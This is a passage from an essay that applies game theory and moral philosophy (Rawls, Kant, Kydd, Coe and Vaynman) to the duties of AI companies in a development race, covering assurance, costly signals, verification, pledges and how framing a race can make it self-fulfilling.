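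A developer can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and still be willing to do its fair share once it knows that others are doing theirs. Such a developer chooses as if it were in an assurance game, and Sen thought people with prisoner's dilemma preferences would do better to act this way. Doubt about whether others will do their share gives it a genuine reason to race. Doubt therefore excuses a developer for racing only if it would restrain itself were the doubt removed.

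In the assurance game, a developer that races out of reasonable fear doesn't exploit its rivals, because it isn't trying to profit from their restraint. If they are holding back, it ends up with 3 points when it could have had 4. Each rival loses more, falling from 4 to 0. That may be just as bad for them as deliberate free-riding, but the developer's fault is that it misjudged them.

Immanuel Kant takes a similar position on property in the *Doctrine of Right* (§42). He holds that no one has to refrain from encroaching on what another person possesses unless that person gives him equal assurance of showing the same restraint. Someone without this assurance need not wait to be robbed before acting. But in the same section, Kant also holds that people who can't avoid living side by side have a duty to end the situation that makes this distrust reasonable. They ought to leave the state of nature,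 in which no public authority secures anyone's rights, and enter a condition in which one does.

Rawls's natural duty of justice supports the same conclusion for developers. Two companies that race only because they distrust each other get 2 points each, but with good assurance they would get 4 each. Because assurance would leave both better off, neither can easily claim that helping to set it up is too great a burden. A developer that says it races out of fear, but refuses to talk or to let anyone check its conduct, is helping to maintain the danger it fears, and its excuse weakens the longer it refuses.

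In a prisoner's dilemma, better information wouldn't end the race, so the duty to help establish a just arrangement instead requires companies to support rules with penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. This also demands little sacrifice by the companies' own reckoning, because an enforced agreement would give each of them 3 points instead of 2. Only a company in a deadlock could object that such rules would leave it worse off.

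Promises can provide some of this assurance without a government. Rawls compares their role to that of Hobbes's sovereign. A party that has to act first may hold back for fear that the other will not follow, even if the other would have. To reassure the first party, the second can deliberately take on an obligation by promising to follow. If B promises to delay its training run once A has delayed, B has an obligation to do so in both games. In the assurance game, B already has an interest in keeping the promise, but in the prisoner's dilemma B would gain one point by breaking it, and only the obligation weighs against doing so.

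Rawls adds that a promise reassures people only if they have reason to think the other party wants to keep its obligations. He also holds that some promises don't bind, including those made under threat or because someone deceitfully withheld relevant information. A developer that agreed to a delay because its rival had hidden a finished training run could therefore withdraw.

The table sums up what a developer owes its rivals in each case.

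| What rivals are doing | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back | Restraint, at a cost of T − R. Racing is free-riding. | Restraint, which costs nothing once the developer is sure of them. |
| Racing | No restraint | No restraint |
| Impossible to tell | Doubt doesn't excuse a developer that would race anyway. It should support rules that make cheating unprofitable. | Racing from reasonable fear isn't exploitation, but the developer must help to end the uncertainty. |

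### Doing one's part when others do not

Some philosophers would deny that a duty can lapse because other people neglect theirs. A man who believes that everyone should give a tenth of their income to the poor doesn't usually stop giving when he learns that his neighbours give nothing. Kates, in *Justice in Nonideal Theory*, discusses such a principle, which the philosopher Liam Murphy proposed for beneficence, the duty to promote other people's well-being. According to Kates, Murphy holds that even when others don't do their share, each person must do what he would have to do if everyone complied, and no more.

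Whether this principle extends to an AI race depends on whom the restraint is for. The man's gift feeds somebody whether or not his neighbours give. A developer's restraint does nothing comparable for rivals who keep racing. It mainly improves their position, so any duty of restraint owed to them should lapse. But if having one fewer racer reduces the danger to the public, restraint does resemble the gift. The developer may well still owe it to the public, who have not failed in any duty of their own.

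What counts as a developer's share is also unclear. In the prisoner's dilemma, a three-month delay lowers the developer's payoff by one point if rivals delay too and by two points if they race. If the share is the delay itself, the developer still owes three months when rivals race. If the share is the sacrifice the developer would make if everyone complied, it then owes only one point's worth of delay, perhaps six weeks. In the assurance game, the delay would require no sacrifice if everyone complied, so limiting the sacrifice to that amount would excuse the developer from any restraint that lowers its payoff. It would be strange if the developer owed the public least in the game where restraint by everyone would be easiest, which is a reason to define the share by the conduct it requires rather than by the size of the sacrifice.

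Kates, by contrast, objects that Murphy's principle is too lenient. If the aim is to help people in need, he argues, it makes no sense to refuse help that requires little or no sacrifice because one has already done one's fair share. Doing more than others is unfair to those who do it, but the people in need suffer more from being left without help. Kates concludes that those who want to advance justice may have to do more than their fair share when others do less, which philosophers call taking up the slack.

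The argument is persuasive in simple rescues. If two adults are standing by a pond where two children are drowning, and one adult walks away, it would be wrong for the other to save one child and leave the second to drown. It is harder to see how a developer in a race could do a rival's share as well as its own. It can't pause twice, and pausing for longer may not slow its rivals. It could still do more than its share in other ways, such as giving its safety research to rivals that are racing or paying for independent tests of their models.

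A developer may also have less room to impose risks of its own when a rival is reckless. Suppose the public could reasonably accept a 2 percent risk of disaster from AI, and two developers would each be entitled to impose half of it. If one recklessly imposes 1.8 percent, only 0.2 percent is left for the other. The careful developer could rightly object that it is losing most of its share because of its rival's misconduct. But a disaster would be no easier for the public to survive if the company that caused it had stayed within its fair share.

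In Rawls's theory, the duty to help others holds only if one can help "without excessive risk or loss to oneself", so a developer need not ruin itself to make up for its rivals' recklessness. Kates adds that when others fail to do their share, the right response may be a different action rather than more of the same one. A company could use that idea to defend racing by arguing that the public is safer with a careful developer at the frontier than without one.

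### What the race does to everyone else

When rivals race, they release a developer only from what it owed them, not from its duties to people outside the race, who had no agreement to break. The most important of these is the duty not to harm others. Rawls makes an exception to the duty to help when helping would involve excessive loss, but he makes no such exception to the duty not to harm. He also finds it plausible that a duty not to do harm outweighs a duty to do good where the two can be clearly told apart. So a developer that would suffer badly by staying out of a race can't simply pass the loss on to strangers.

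How much this duty forbids depends on how much one more racer adds to the danger. In one row of the earlier worked example, the risk of disaster was 25 percent with one racer and 30 percent with two. If the disaster would kill a million people, the second racer adds 50,000 expected deaths. The first racer's misconduct doesn't justify adding those deaths, just as one driver's speeding doesn't entitle another to speed through the same village.

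If one company racing is enough to cause all the harm, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, neither company would save anyone by stopping while the other races. Yet together they cause a disaster that they would prevent if both stopped. The duty not to harm then gives little guidance to either company alone, and the duty to help establish a just arrangement matters more, because only joint restraint can protect the public.

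Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy argues against stopping alone, which implies that a careful developer may reduce the danger by keeping up. If that is true, racing doesn't harm the public on balance, and the duty not to harm doesn't forbid it. But the claim needs strong evidence, because a company that is wrong about its own good influence will have made a catastrophe more likely, and Kates proposes that the greater the moral risk in a decision, the better one's grounds for it must be.

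Such a company also owes the public an explanation. Rawls counts mutual respect among the natural duties, and it requires people to give reasons in good faith when their actions materially affect others' interests. Those reasons must take everyone's good into account, so "our rivals are racing" isn't enough. A developer would have to tell the public how much risk it thinks it is adding and why it believes the public would be worse off if it stopped.

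## How much assurance is enough, and who must provide it?

A developer's duty of fairness is assurance-conditioned, meaning that it binds only when the developer has enough assurance that its rivals will do their part. How much assurance is enough remains an open question. The threshold p\* is the level of confidence above which restraint serves the developer's own interests, so it doesn't settle how much assurance the duty requires. A developer may owe restraint at a much lower level of confidence, because its own payoffs leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

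### Counting what outsiders lose

In one row of the earlier worked example, the risk of disaster was 25 percent with one racer and 30 percent with two, and the payoffs were T = 0.5, R = 0.6, P = 0.05 and S = −0.25. A developer that holds back gains 0.1 if its rival also holds back and loses 0.3 if the rival races, so p\* is 0.75.

Suppose that a disaster does 2 units of harm to outsiders for every 1 it does to each developer, and that the developer must count the harm to outsiders. The expected harm to outsiders is 0.5 (25 percent of 2) if one developer races and 0.6 (30 percent of 2) if both do. Subtracting 0.5 from T and S and 0.6 from P gives the second row of the table. R stays the same because mutual restraint carries no risk.

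| Cost of a disaster to outsiders | T | R | P | S | p\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.55 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.6 | −1.75 | −1.75 | 0 |

The threshold falls for two reasons. Restraint now gains 0.6 if the rival also holds back, because together they spare outsiders the whole 25 percent risk. It loses only 0.2 if the rival races, because a developer that stays out at least spares outsiders the 5 points of risk it would have added. The new threshold is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.25. For any outside cost X up to 6, the formula is

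**p\* = (0.3 − 0.05X) / (0.4 + 0.2X)**

At X = 6, the harm a second racer does to outsiders (0.05 × 6) equals what the developer loses by holding back alone, and the threshold reaches zero. If X is above 6, the developer should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race.

The first row gives a prudential threshold, and the other two give moral thresholds. A developer that is 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back serves its own interests best by racing, but it ought to hold back if a disaster would cause outsiders a loss of 2.

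The calculation assumes that a developer must give a stranger's loss the same weight as an equal loss of its own. This is a moral premise that the arithmetic can't establish, and the threshold depends heavily on it. If the developer may give a stranger's loss half the weight, an outside loss of 2 counts as 1 and the threshold is about 42 percent. The case for full weight is that outsiders neither chose the risk nor share the prize. Askell and colleagues draw a comparison with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. Someone who thinks it especially wrong to endanger strangers for one's own gain would give their losses more than full weight, which lowers the threshold further.

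A developer that counts outsiders' losses must also count their gains, and supporters of racing think those gains are large. Suppose outsiders gain 0.5 from having AI sooner whenever a race ends without a disaster. With an outside cost of 2, the moral threshold rises from 25 percent to about 44 percent. If outsiders gain 0.8, the threshold reaches 100 percent. Two developers who both give outsiders full weight can therefore still disagree about whether to race.

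An outside cost of 6 is low for a disaster that kills many people, so in this example any such disaster would make restraint a duty whatever the rival did. But the threshold also depends heavily on how much risk a second racer adds. If a second racer raised the risk from 25 percent to only 25.5 percent, the threshold would reach zero only at an outside cost of about 74. If it added no risk, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, the threshold would be 19 percent at an outside cost of 6 and would never reach zero, however high the outside cost.

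### Five rivals instead of one

Suppose a developer has five rivals, and any one of them can spoil the benefits of restraint by racing. If they decide independently and are equally likely to hold back, the chance that all five do so is the chance for one rival raised to the fifth power. To be 75 percent sure of all five, the developer must be about 94 percent sure of each. To reach the moral threshold of 25 percent, it must still be about 76 percent sure of each. Counting outsiders' losses therefore makes restraint a duty in many more cases, but in a crowded race a developer may still not be confident enough in its rivals to be obliged to hold back.

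Both figures fall if the rivals' decisions depend on one another. If all five would obey the same law, for example, the developer only needs to be 75 percent sure that the law will pass. The figures also fall if restraint is worthwhile as long as at least four of the five rivals hold back. The developer then needs to be about 81 percent sure of each rival to meet the prudential threshold and 55 percent sure to meet the moral one. A developer that wants its rivals to join an agreement should therefore look for terms that still work if one of them defects.

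### Duties that remain under uncertainty

A developer whose confidence is below the moral threshold doesn't have to hold back, but under Rawls's natural duty of justice it should still help to create assurance. The philosopher Stephanie Collins gives another reason to do so in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). She argues that only agents can have duties to act, and only when they are able to fulfil them. No single company can slow the whole industry, and "the industry" is not an agent, because nobody can decide on its behalf. The claim that the industry ought to slow down therefore seems to give nobody a duty. Collins answers that each individual can have a "collectivisation duty", a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act.

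If a fallen tree blocks a road and it takes three people to move it, one person has no duty to strain at it alone if the other two refuse to help, though she may well have a duty to ask them.

Collins writes about individual people, but a developer is a company. In *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015) ask how individuals' obligations, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, apply to group agents, and argue for parity between the two. A company has managers who can decide and act for it, so it is a much better candidate for such duties than an industry.

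Kahn's *Injustice and collectivization in world politics* bases collectivisation duties, which are duties to help form a group that can act, on the harm people are likely to do. Those who will probably contribute to an injustice must act now to prevent their own contribution. This argument applies to a developer that expects to race if nothing changes. Its duty to help form a group follows from its duty not to harm others, so it can't as easily excuse itself by citing the sacrifice involved.

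While a developer lacks assurance, these arguments support five duties:

- **To make its own restraint visible.** Restraint that rivals can't see slows the developer down without giving them any reason to slow down too.
- **To accept verification.** Only the developer can open its own offices and records, so rivals can't get this evidence without its help.
- **To offer restraint on stated conditions.** The offer should specify what the developer would stop doing, from what date, and what evidence about its rivals would satisfy it.
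- **To answer others' offers.** A developer that can't accept an offer should say which term it objects to, because the company that made the offer can't tell silence from a refusal.
- **Not to spread false alarm about rivals.** A rumour that lowers a developer's confidence in a rival from 80 to 70 percent is enough to take it below a threshold of 75.

In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins directly supports the duties to make and answer offers. She holds that individuals must signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than the total they could do separately. On false alarm, Askell and colleagues warn that needlessly adversarial talk about AI development can become self-fulfilling. They also consider it a harmful misconception to overestimate how much companies' interests conflict. A developer with good evidence that a rival is racing should still say so, since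 false reassurance can also lead others to make mistakes.

In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, a reply to a later book by Collins, Schwenkenbecher suggests starting from what people know when deciding what they owe together. On this approach, if five companies would each hold back along with the others, but none knows that the others are willing, they may have to share that information before they have a duty to hold back. A company that hides its willingness helps keep all five from having that duty.

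One objection is that these duties are conditional too. A developer that doubts its rivals will respond could excuse itself from making offers for the same reason it excuses itself from restraint, since forming a group would be as hopeless as pausing alone. But a developer gives up far less by making an offer than by pausing. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 0.55 more to a developer than mutual racing (R − P). If publishing its conditions lowers its payoff by 0.01, it should publish them as long as this has at least about a 2 percent chance of leading to mutual restraint. If admitting evaluators lowers its payoff by 0.1, the chance must be at least about 18 percent. Counting a harm of 2 to outsiders roughly halves both figures. The duties can lapse when rivals have turned down every reasonable offer, but a developer that has made no offers can hardly know that its rivals would refuse.

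Competition law is another obstacle because it prevents companies from colluding at the public's expense. A developer that can't lawfully agree on limits with its rivals can still publish its own conditions and ask the government to permit an agreement or impose one.

### A first step that a racer would not take

An offer does little to raise rivals' confidence if a company that planned to race would make it too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this point. Players reassure each other with costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy player would lose too much by taking. The signals work if trustworthy players will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

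Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe Kydd's model and test it in a laboratory. Each player is either trustworthy or untrustworthy and knows only its own type. A trustworthy player has the payoffs of an assurance game (R = 2, T = 1, P = 0, S = −1), and an untrustworthy one has those of a prisoner's dilemma (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1). The players play two rounds, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. The stakes can be smaller or larger in the first round than in the second.

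Suppose each player thinks there is a one-third chance that the other is trustworthy. In a single round, a trustworthy player holds back only if it is at least 50 percent confident that the other is trustworthy, so without a signal everyone races. Suppose also that there are two rounds, and that players take restraint in the first as proof of trustworthiness. The total expected payoffs over both rounds are as follows.

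| Size of first-round stakes relative to second | Trustworthy player: restraint | Trustworthy player: racing | Untrustworthy player: restraint | Untrustworthy player: racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

At a size of 0.4, an untrustworthy player would also hold back at first, to exploit its partner when more is at stake, so restraint is only weak evidence of trustworthiness. At 3, even a trustworthy player won't risk holding back. At any size between about 0.67 and 2, such as 0.8, only the trustworthy player does better by holding back, so its restraint is convincing.

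Kydd showed that such a range exists no matter how little the players trust each other at first, but it can be very narrow. If each thinks the other is only 10 percent likely to be trustworthy, the first round must be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second. Two companies that can only guess at each other's payoffs could easily miss that range.

In the experiment, 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, played the game for money. Costly restraint was more convincing, as Kydd's theory predicts. Trustworthy players accounted for less than 60 percent of first-round restraint at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Trustworthy pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. But when initial trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at moderate stakes. First steps help, but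 people often discount them, especially when they start with little trust.

We can apply the model to AI by asking whether a company bent on winning would have done the same thing. Such a company would readily publish a statement of principles, and it might hire safety researchers simply because customers want reliable products. It would be less willing to delay its best model long enough to risk losing its lead. Even a delay that long may prove little if the company expects the decisive part of the race to come later, because it could give up six weeks now to gain its rivals' trust and exploit that trust when the largest prize is at stake. Companies therefore need to reassure each other again as the stakes rise. Askell and colleagues recommend increasing openness in stages for a similar reason, so that no company has much to gain by cheating at any one stage.

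### Pledges and evaluators

Developers have tried matched pledges, in which one company promises to do what another has promised, and outside evaluators who work inside a company. Suppose a developer thinks a rival is as likely to race as to hold back. If the rival would make a pledge in either case, the pledge doesn't show whether the rival is complying, and the developer's confidence that it will hold back stays at 50 percent.

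An evaluator can raise that confidence even if it often fails to catch cheats. If three of six such rivals race and an evaluator catches two of them, it gives clean reports to the third racer and the three honest companies. Three of the four clean reports are then correct, so a developer that reads one can be 75 percent confident that the rival is honest, which meets the prudential threshold in the example. With five rivals, the evaluator would have to catch about 94 percent of racers to reach the prudential threshold, but only about 68 percent to reach the moral one.

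Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment from verification by whether it changes the payoffs. A commitment does, for example by making a company that breaks its word lose its reputation. If one player credibly commits to restraint as long as the other also holds back, the other has reason to make the same commitment. But higher stakes require stronger commitments, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise between states could be strong enough when survival is at risk. Verification lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs, and in an assurance game that is enough.

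A matched pledge is much more useful when outsiders can see whether a company has kept it. They can do this with OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's on embedded evaluators, because the evaluators know whether they have access. Matched pledges can also fail because each company waits for the other to begin. A fixed starting date for both would avoid this.

Evaluators may also need the backing of a public authority, because an evaluator that can only publish its findings depends on others to act on them. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes of industry self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose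 real penalties.

### What inspection gives away

A company may have good reasons to resist inspection even if it is keeping its promises. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to agreements between states. Inspectors who check that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement therefore has to meet two requirements:

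- Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the monitored state has no reason to try it (transparency).
- Monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would do better to exploit what it learns than to keep the agreement (security).

No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe. In the model, nothing else rules one out. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always find a level of monitoring, short of perfect, that worked, however tempting it was to cheat.

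By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. So a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

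The conflict is milder when the banned activity is large, slow and easy to tell apart from permitted ones, and when the same place holds few other secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which they could count by espionage, without inspections. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces.

AI companies have the same problem with trade secrets. An evaluator who checks a training schedule may also see the methods that give the company its lead. But an independent evaluator could do the inspection and tell rivals only whether the company was complying, which would satisfy the security requirement as long as nothing leaked. A company can therefore meet its duty to accept verification and still keep its secrets. If it rejects one form of inspection because it reveals too much, it should propose another that reveals less.

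Katzke and Futerman apply Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. They think an agreement covering AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both will be widespread. They are more hopeful about a ban on building superintelligence, which would currently require the very largest data centres. States could protect other secrets by keeping those data centres separate from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman name several verification methods that could support one another.

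| Method | What it could show | What it might miss | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other observation from outside | Construction of very large data centres | What the computers are doing | Few |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and broken promises | Projects known only to a loyal few | Whatever the whistleblower discloses |
| Outside auditors | Training schedules and safety tests | Work at sites they don't visit | Methods and product plans |
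| Controls built into chips | How large groups of chips are being used | Chips without the controls | Depends on what the chips record |

There is less hope of verifying an agreement among companies to slow down. Katzke and Futerman are considering a state project that would be separate from ordinary commercial AI, but a frontier developer's next model is its main commercial product. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether it is training that model or serving customers. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

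Developers could begin with limits that outsiders can check without access to secrets, such as a cap on the size of new data centres, much as the great powers began by limiting warships. Such a cap would slow the race only indirectly, since companies could still improve their methods. It would also do little about existing data centres, which would still need auditors.

### Should the leader go first?

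If companies need one of them to make the first sacrifice, the leader seems the obvious choice. A developer nine months ahead can pause for three months and still be ahead. Its pause also removes one reason its rivals have to race, the fear of falling even further behind.

The leader may reply that its lead keeps the race safe. Suppose the leader is careful and its closest rival is reckless, so that the risk of disaster is 30 percent if both race but 40 percent if only the rival does. A leader that stops alone then makes the public less safe. A leader that stays in the race may also do harm by giving up too much of its lead, because companies are more tempted to cut corners when they are close together.

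Even with this reply, the leader still has to ask how likely the rival is to follow. In this example, there is no risk if both stop. If the leader stops and the rival has a 25 percent chance of following, there is a 75 percent chance of a 40 percent risk, or 30 percent overall, the same as if the leader had kept racing. At any higher chance, stopping first makes the public safer, even though the leader is right about its rival. The leader can also limit the danger by announcing a pause of fixed length and extending it only if evaluators confirm that the rival has paused too.

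The pause must still be long enough to give rivals evidence that the company is not bent on winning. If a company with a nine-month lead pauses for two weeks, its rivals learn little, because a company bent on winning could do the same and keep most of its lead. If it pauses for nine months, it may create the close race it fears. A pause of two or three months might avoid both problems, though the right length depends on how fast rivals are catching up, which the leader may not know.

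Companies that are behind in the race could also move first. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Such a promise would let a careful leader take more time without losing its lead. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's project qualified, and it would have strong commercial reasons to decide that it didn't.

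A less drastic option for a laggard is to commit in advance to pausing if the leader does, and to admit evaluators who can confirm that it has paused. In the example, this commitment only has to raise the leader's estimate of the chance that it will be followed above 25 percent for the leader's pause to be worthwhile for the public. A laggard that complains about the leader's speed but refuses to make this commitment is withholding the assurance the leader needs to pause.

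## Can a developer pick the model that excuses it?

A developer that refuses to commit itself can still offer a reason for racing. It can say that racing is inevitable because someone else would build the same systems if it stopped, which describes a prisoner's dilemma. Or it can say that it would gladly stop if its rivals did, which describes an assurance game. Since nobody has measured the payoffs, a developer has some freedom to choose the description that suits it.

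### What each excuse commits a company to

In a prisoner's dilemma, self-interested companies will race as long as the payoffs stay as they are, but a law can change the payoffs, so racing isn't inevitable. A company that sincerely feels trapped should want such a law, because enforced restraint would leave it better off. If a company opposes every rule that would also bind its rivals, it probably prefers the race.

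Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes how American companies and investors have used the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before developers released powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When OpenAI commented on the American government's AI Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the race as a reason to build data centres faster and loosen copyright rules.

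A company can fairly object that a California law doesn't bind Chinese developers, and a penalty on only one player doesn't end a prisoner's dilemma. But that objection doesn't apply to an agreement that would bind both countries.

A company's promise to stop if others stop is sincere if the company would welcome the others stopping and helps to bring that about. Even then, the promise justifies racing only while the company reasonably doubts that its rivals would stop. Some companies may want to use both excuses, telling legislators that China will race whatever America does and telling the public that they would stop if everyone did. Both statements can be true, but if China is certain to race and "everyone" includes China, the promise commits the company to nothing. To commit itself, the company would have to say which rivals must stop.

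### Can a model make itself true?

A description of a race can also change how the competitors behave. Kopec (2016), in *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy*, argues that this has probably happened in climate negotiations. Game theorists usually model these talks as a tragedy of the commons, in which each country keeps the benefits of its own emissions while everyone shares the damage. Kopec treats the prisoner's dilemma as a special case of this model. The theorists predicted that countries would break their agreements, and the talks mostly went badly for two decades. The prediction may have contributed to this, since a country that expects others to cheat has less reason to comply.

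Kopec takes five signs of a self-fulfilling model from the work of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie:

- The model makes simplifying assumptions that are strictly false.
- People regard it as scientific.
- It is simple but seems to explain a great deal.
- Even people who doubt it have reason to use it.
- People's actions can bring the world closer to its assumptions.

MacKenzie's best-known case is the formula for pricing options (rights to buy an asset later at a fixed price) that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. Traders began to treat the formula's results as fair values, and market prices moved to match them. The formula then seemed extremely accurate until the market turmoil of the late 1980s.

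The prisoner's dilemma model of the AI race plausibly shows all five signs. For example, it assumes that developers care more about winning than about avoiding a dangerous race. A developer that rejects this assumption must still consider that its rivals may accept it and so expect the developer to race.

Suppose two developers are in the assurance game with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, where each should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. A is 80 percent sure that B will hold back. A then reads that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and decides there is a one-in-four chance that B will race whatever happens. This lowers A's confidence to 60 percent, so A races. If B reasons the same way, both race, and observers may conclude that the prisoner's dilemma was the right model, although neither developer's payoffs have changed. The payoffs may change later, for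 example if a developer raises billions by promising investors that it will win and so has more to lose by stopping.

Kopec concedes that the five signs prove nothing by themselves. To show that the model influenced negotiators, researchers would have to ask them whether it had changed their thinking, and then look for changes in what they did. Climate talks may also have failed because the model was correct and countries gained by emitting more.

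Kopec's remedies include admitting where the model's assumptions are false and studying other models in which cooperation can succeed. Ortmann and Veit (2023), in *Theory Roulette*, find these remedies inadequate. They think the real difficulty is that the evidence isn't enough to choose between competing models, and they want a way of choosing that doesn't gamble with existential risk. Their advice may be good for theorists, but a developer could abuse it by choosing a model because it benefits its own business.

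### Does racing provoke racing?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of an actual one. Their concerns include neglect of safety and a greater danger of conflict, and they look for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

Such talk may weaken the people in a rival country who favour restraint. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the American government released its AI Action Plan in 2025. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it shows how the effect could work.

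Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing itself has a similar effect. A country that races may convince its rival that the rival must race too or be dominated. The rival may also wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. In 2025, they thought that states were not yet racing to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. A country that justified racing early by claiming that a race was inevitable could therefore start one.

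Let a be the chance that B holds back if A does, and b the chance that B holds back if A races. In the assurance game above, A's expected payoff is 4a if it holds back and 2 + b if it races. If A's choice has no effect on B, a and b are equal and, as before, A must be two-thirds sure that B will hold back before doing so itself. But if A's racing would reduce the chance that B holds back to 10 percent, A should hold back whenever a is above 52.5 percent.

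With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0), the same calculation gives 73 percent. Restraint could still be A's better choice, but only if it influenced B very strongly. Such strong influence is unlikely if B also has these payoffs, since B would gain by exploiting A's restraint unless it feared retaliation.

A developer that says "they would race anyway" should therefore ask how much of its rivals' racing is a response to its own. If the developer provoked them, their racing is a poor excuse. But rivals that always intended to race would also claim they were provoked.

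### The same game under another name

Liberman and colleagues tested whether a game's name affects how people play it. They had 48 people play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". According to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher in the "Community Game".

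Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, found a smaller difference, about 18 points, between a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when one player chose after the other. The second player already knows what the first did, so the name can't change what she expects. If the word "community" had simply made people want to cooperate, it should have affected her too. The name therefore seems to change what players expect of each other rather than what they want.

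The evidence overall is mixed. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* lists eleven experiments, and those that compared a special name for the game with a neutral one found no statistically significant effect. It also reports a new experiment in Zürich, in which 188 people played in groups of four. Each could keep 20 points or put some into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Calling it the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game" made no clear difference when people played once, but over ten rounds people contributed more in the "Community Game". However, the researchers ran only two sessions under each name and reshuffled the groups within each session, so a few uncooperative people could have affected everyone in a session.

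In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more when the game was called the Wall Street Game, but the effect disappeared once the researchers took players' beliefs into account. The name had the opposite effect here, but the result also suggests that a game's name affects behavior by changing players' expectations.

The players in these experiments knew little about each other, so they could learn something even from the game's name. Frontier developers can study their rivals' releases and hire rivals' former staff, so they probably learn little from the word "race". The word may influence legislators and voters more, since they know less about the companies.

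### Misreading a rival

Real rivals also have to guess each other's payoffs. Plous (1985) studied this problem in the nuclear arms race in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, using a survey of the United States Senate, answers from people standing in for Soviet leaders, and statements by both governments, and concluded that the superpowers might be in a "perceptual dilemma". Plous (1993) defines this in *The Nuclear Arms Race* as a situation where both sides like mutual arms reductions best and disarming alone least, but each believes that the other would most like to be the only one that arms. Each side has the preferences of an assurance game but thinks its opponent has those of a prisoner's dilemma.

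Surveys are weak evidence of this, because politicians have reason to describe their own side as peaceful. Plous also thinks both sides' preferences did resemble a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. But if two AI companies are in a perceptual dilemma, each needs evidence about the other, because learning more about its own good intentions won't reassure it. Plous recommends a clear series of disarmament steps with time limits.

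The opposite mistake is to trust a rival that is in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A has the assurance payoffs above and can openly hold back first. If B is also in an assurance game, B follows and A gets 4. If B is in a prisoner's dilemma, B races and A gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by racing. A also loses 2 points if it races against a B that would have followed, so it should go first only if it thinks B is more likely than not to be in an assurance game.

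A can reduce the danger by trying restraint for a short period. If the trial lasts a tenth of the race, A loses 0.2 points instead of 2 if its trust is misplaced, so A should try it even if there is only about a 10 percent chance that B will follow and keep restraining itself. This assumes that B can't win or build a lasting lead during the trial.

These two mistakes affect outsiders differently. In the earlier example, the risk of disaster was zero under mutual restraint, 25 percent with one racer and 30 percent with two. Racing against a company that would have stopped needlessly exposes outsiders to a 30 percent risk. Trusting a company that then races harms the trusting company but leaves outsiders with a risk of 25 percent instead of 30. If the racing company is unusually reckless, though, or serves a government that would use AI to dominate others, the misplaced trust also harms outsiders.

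### When rivals see different games

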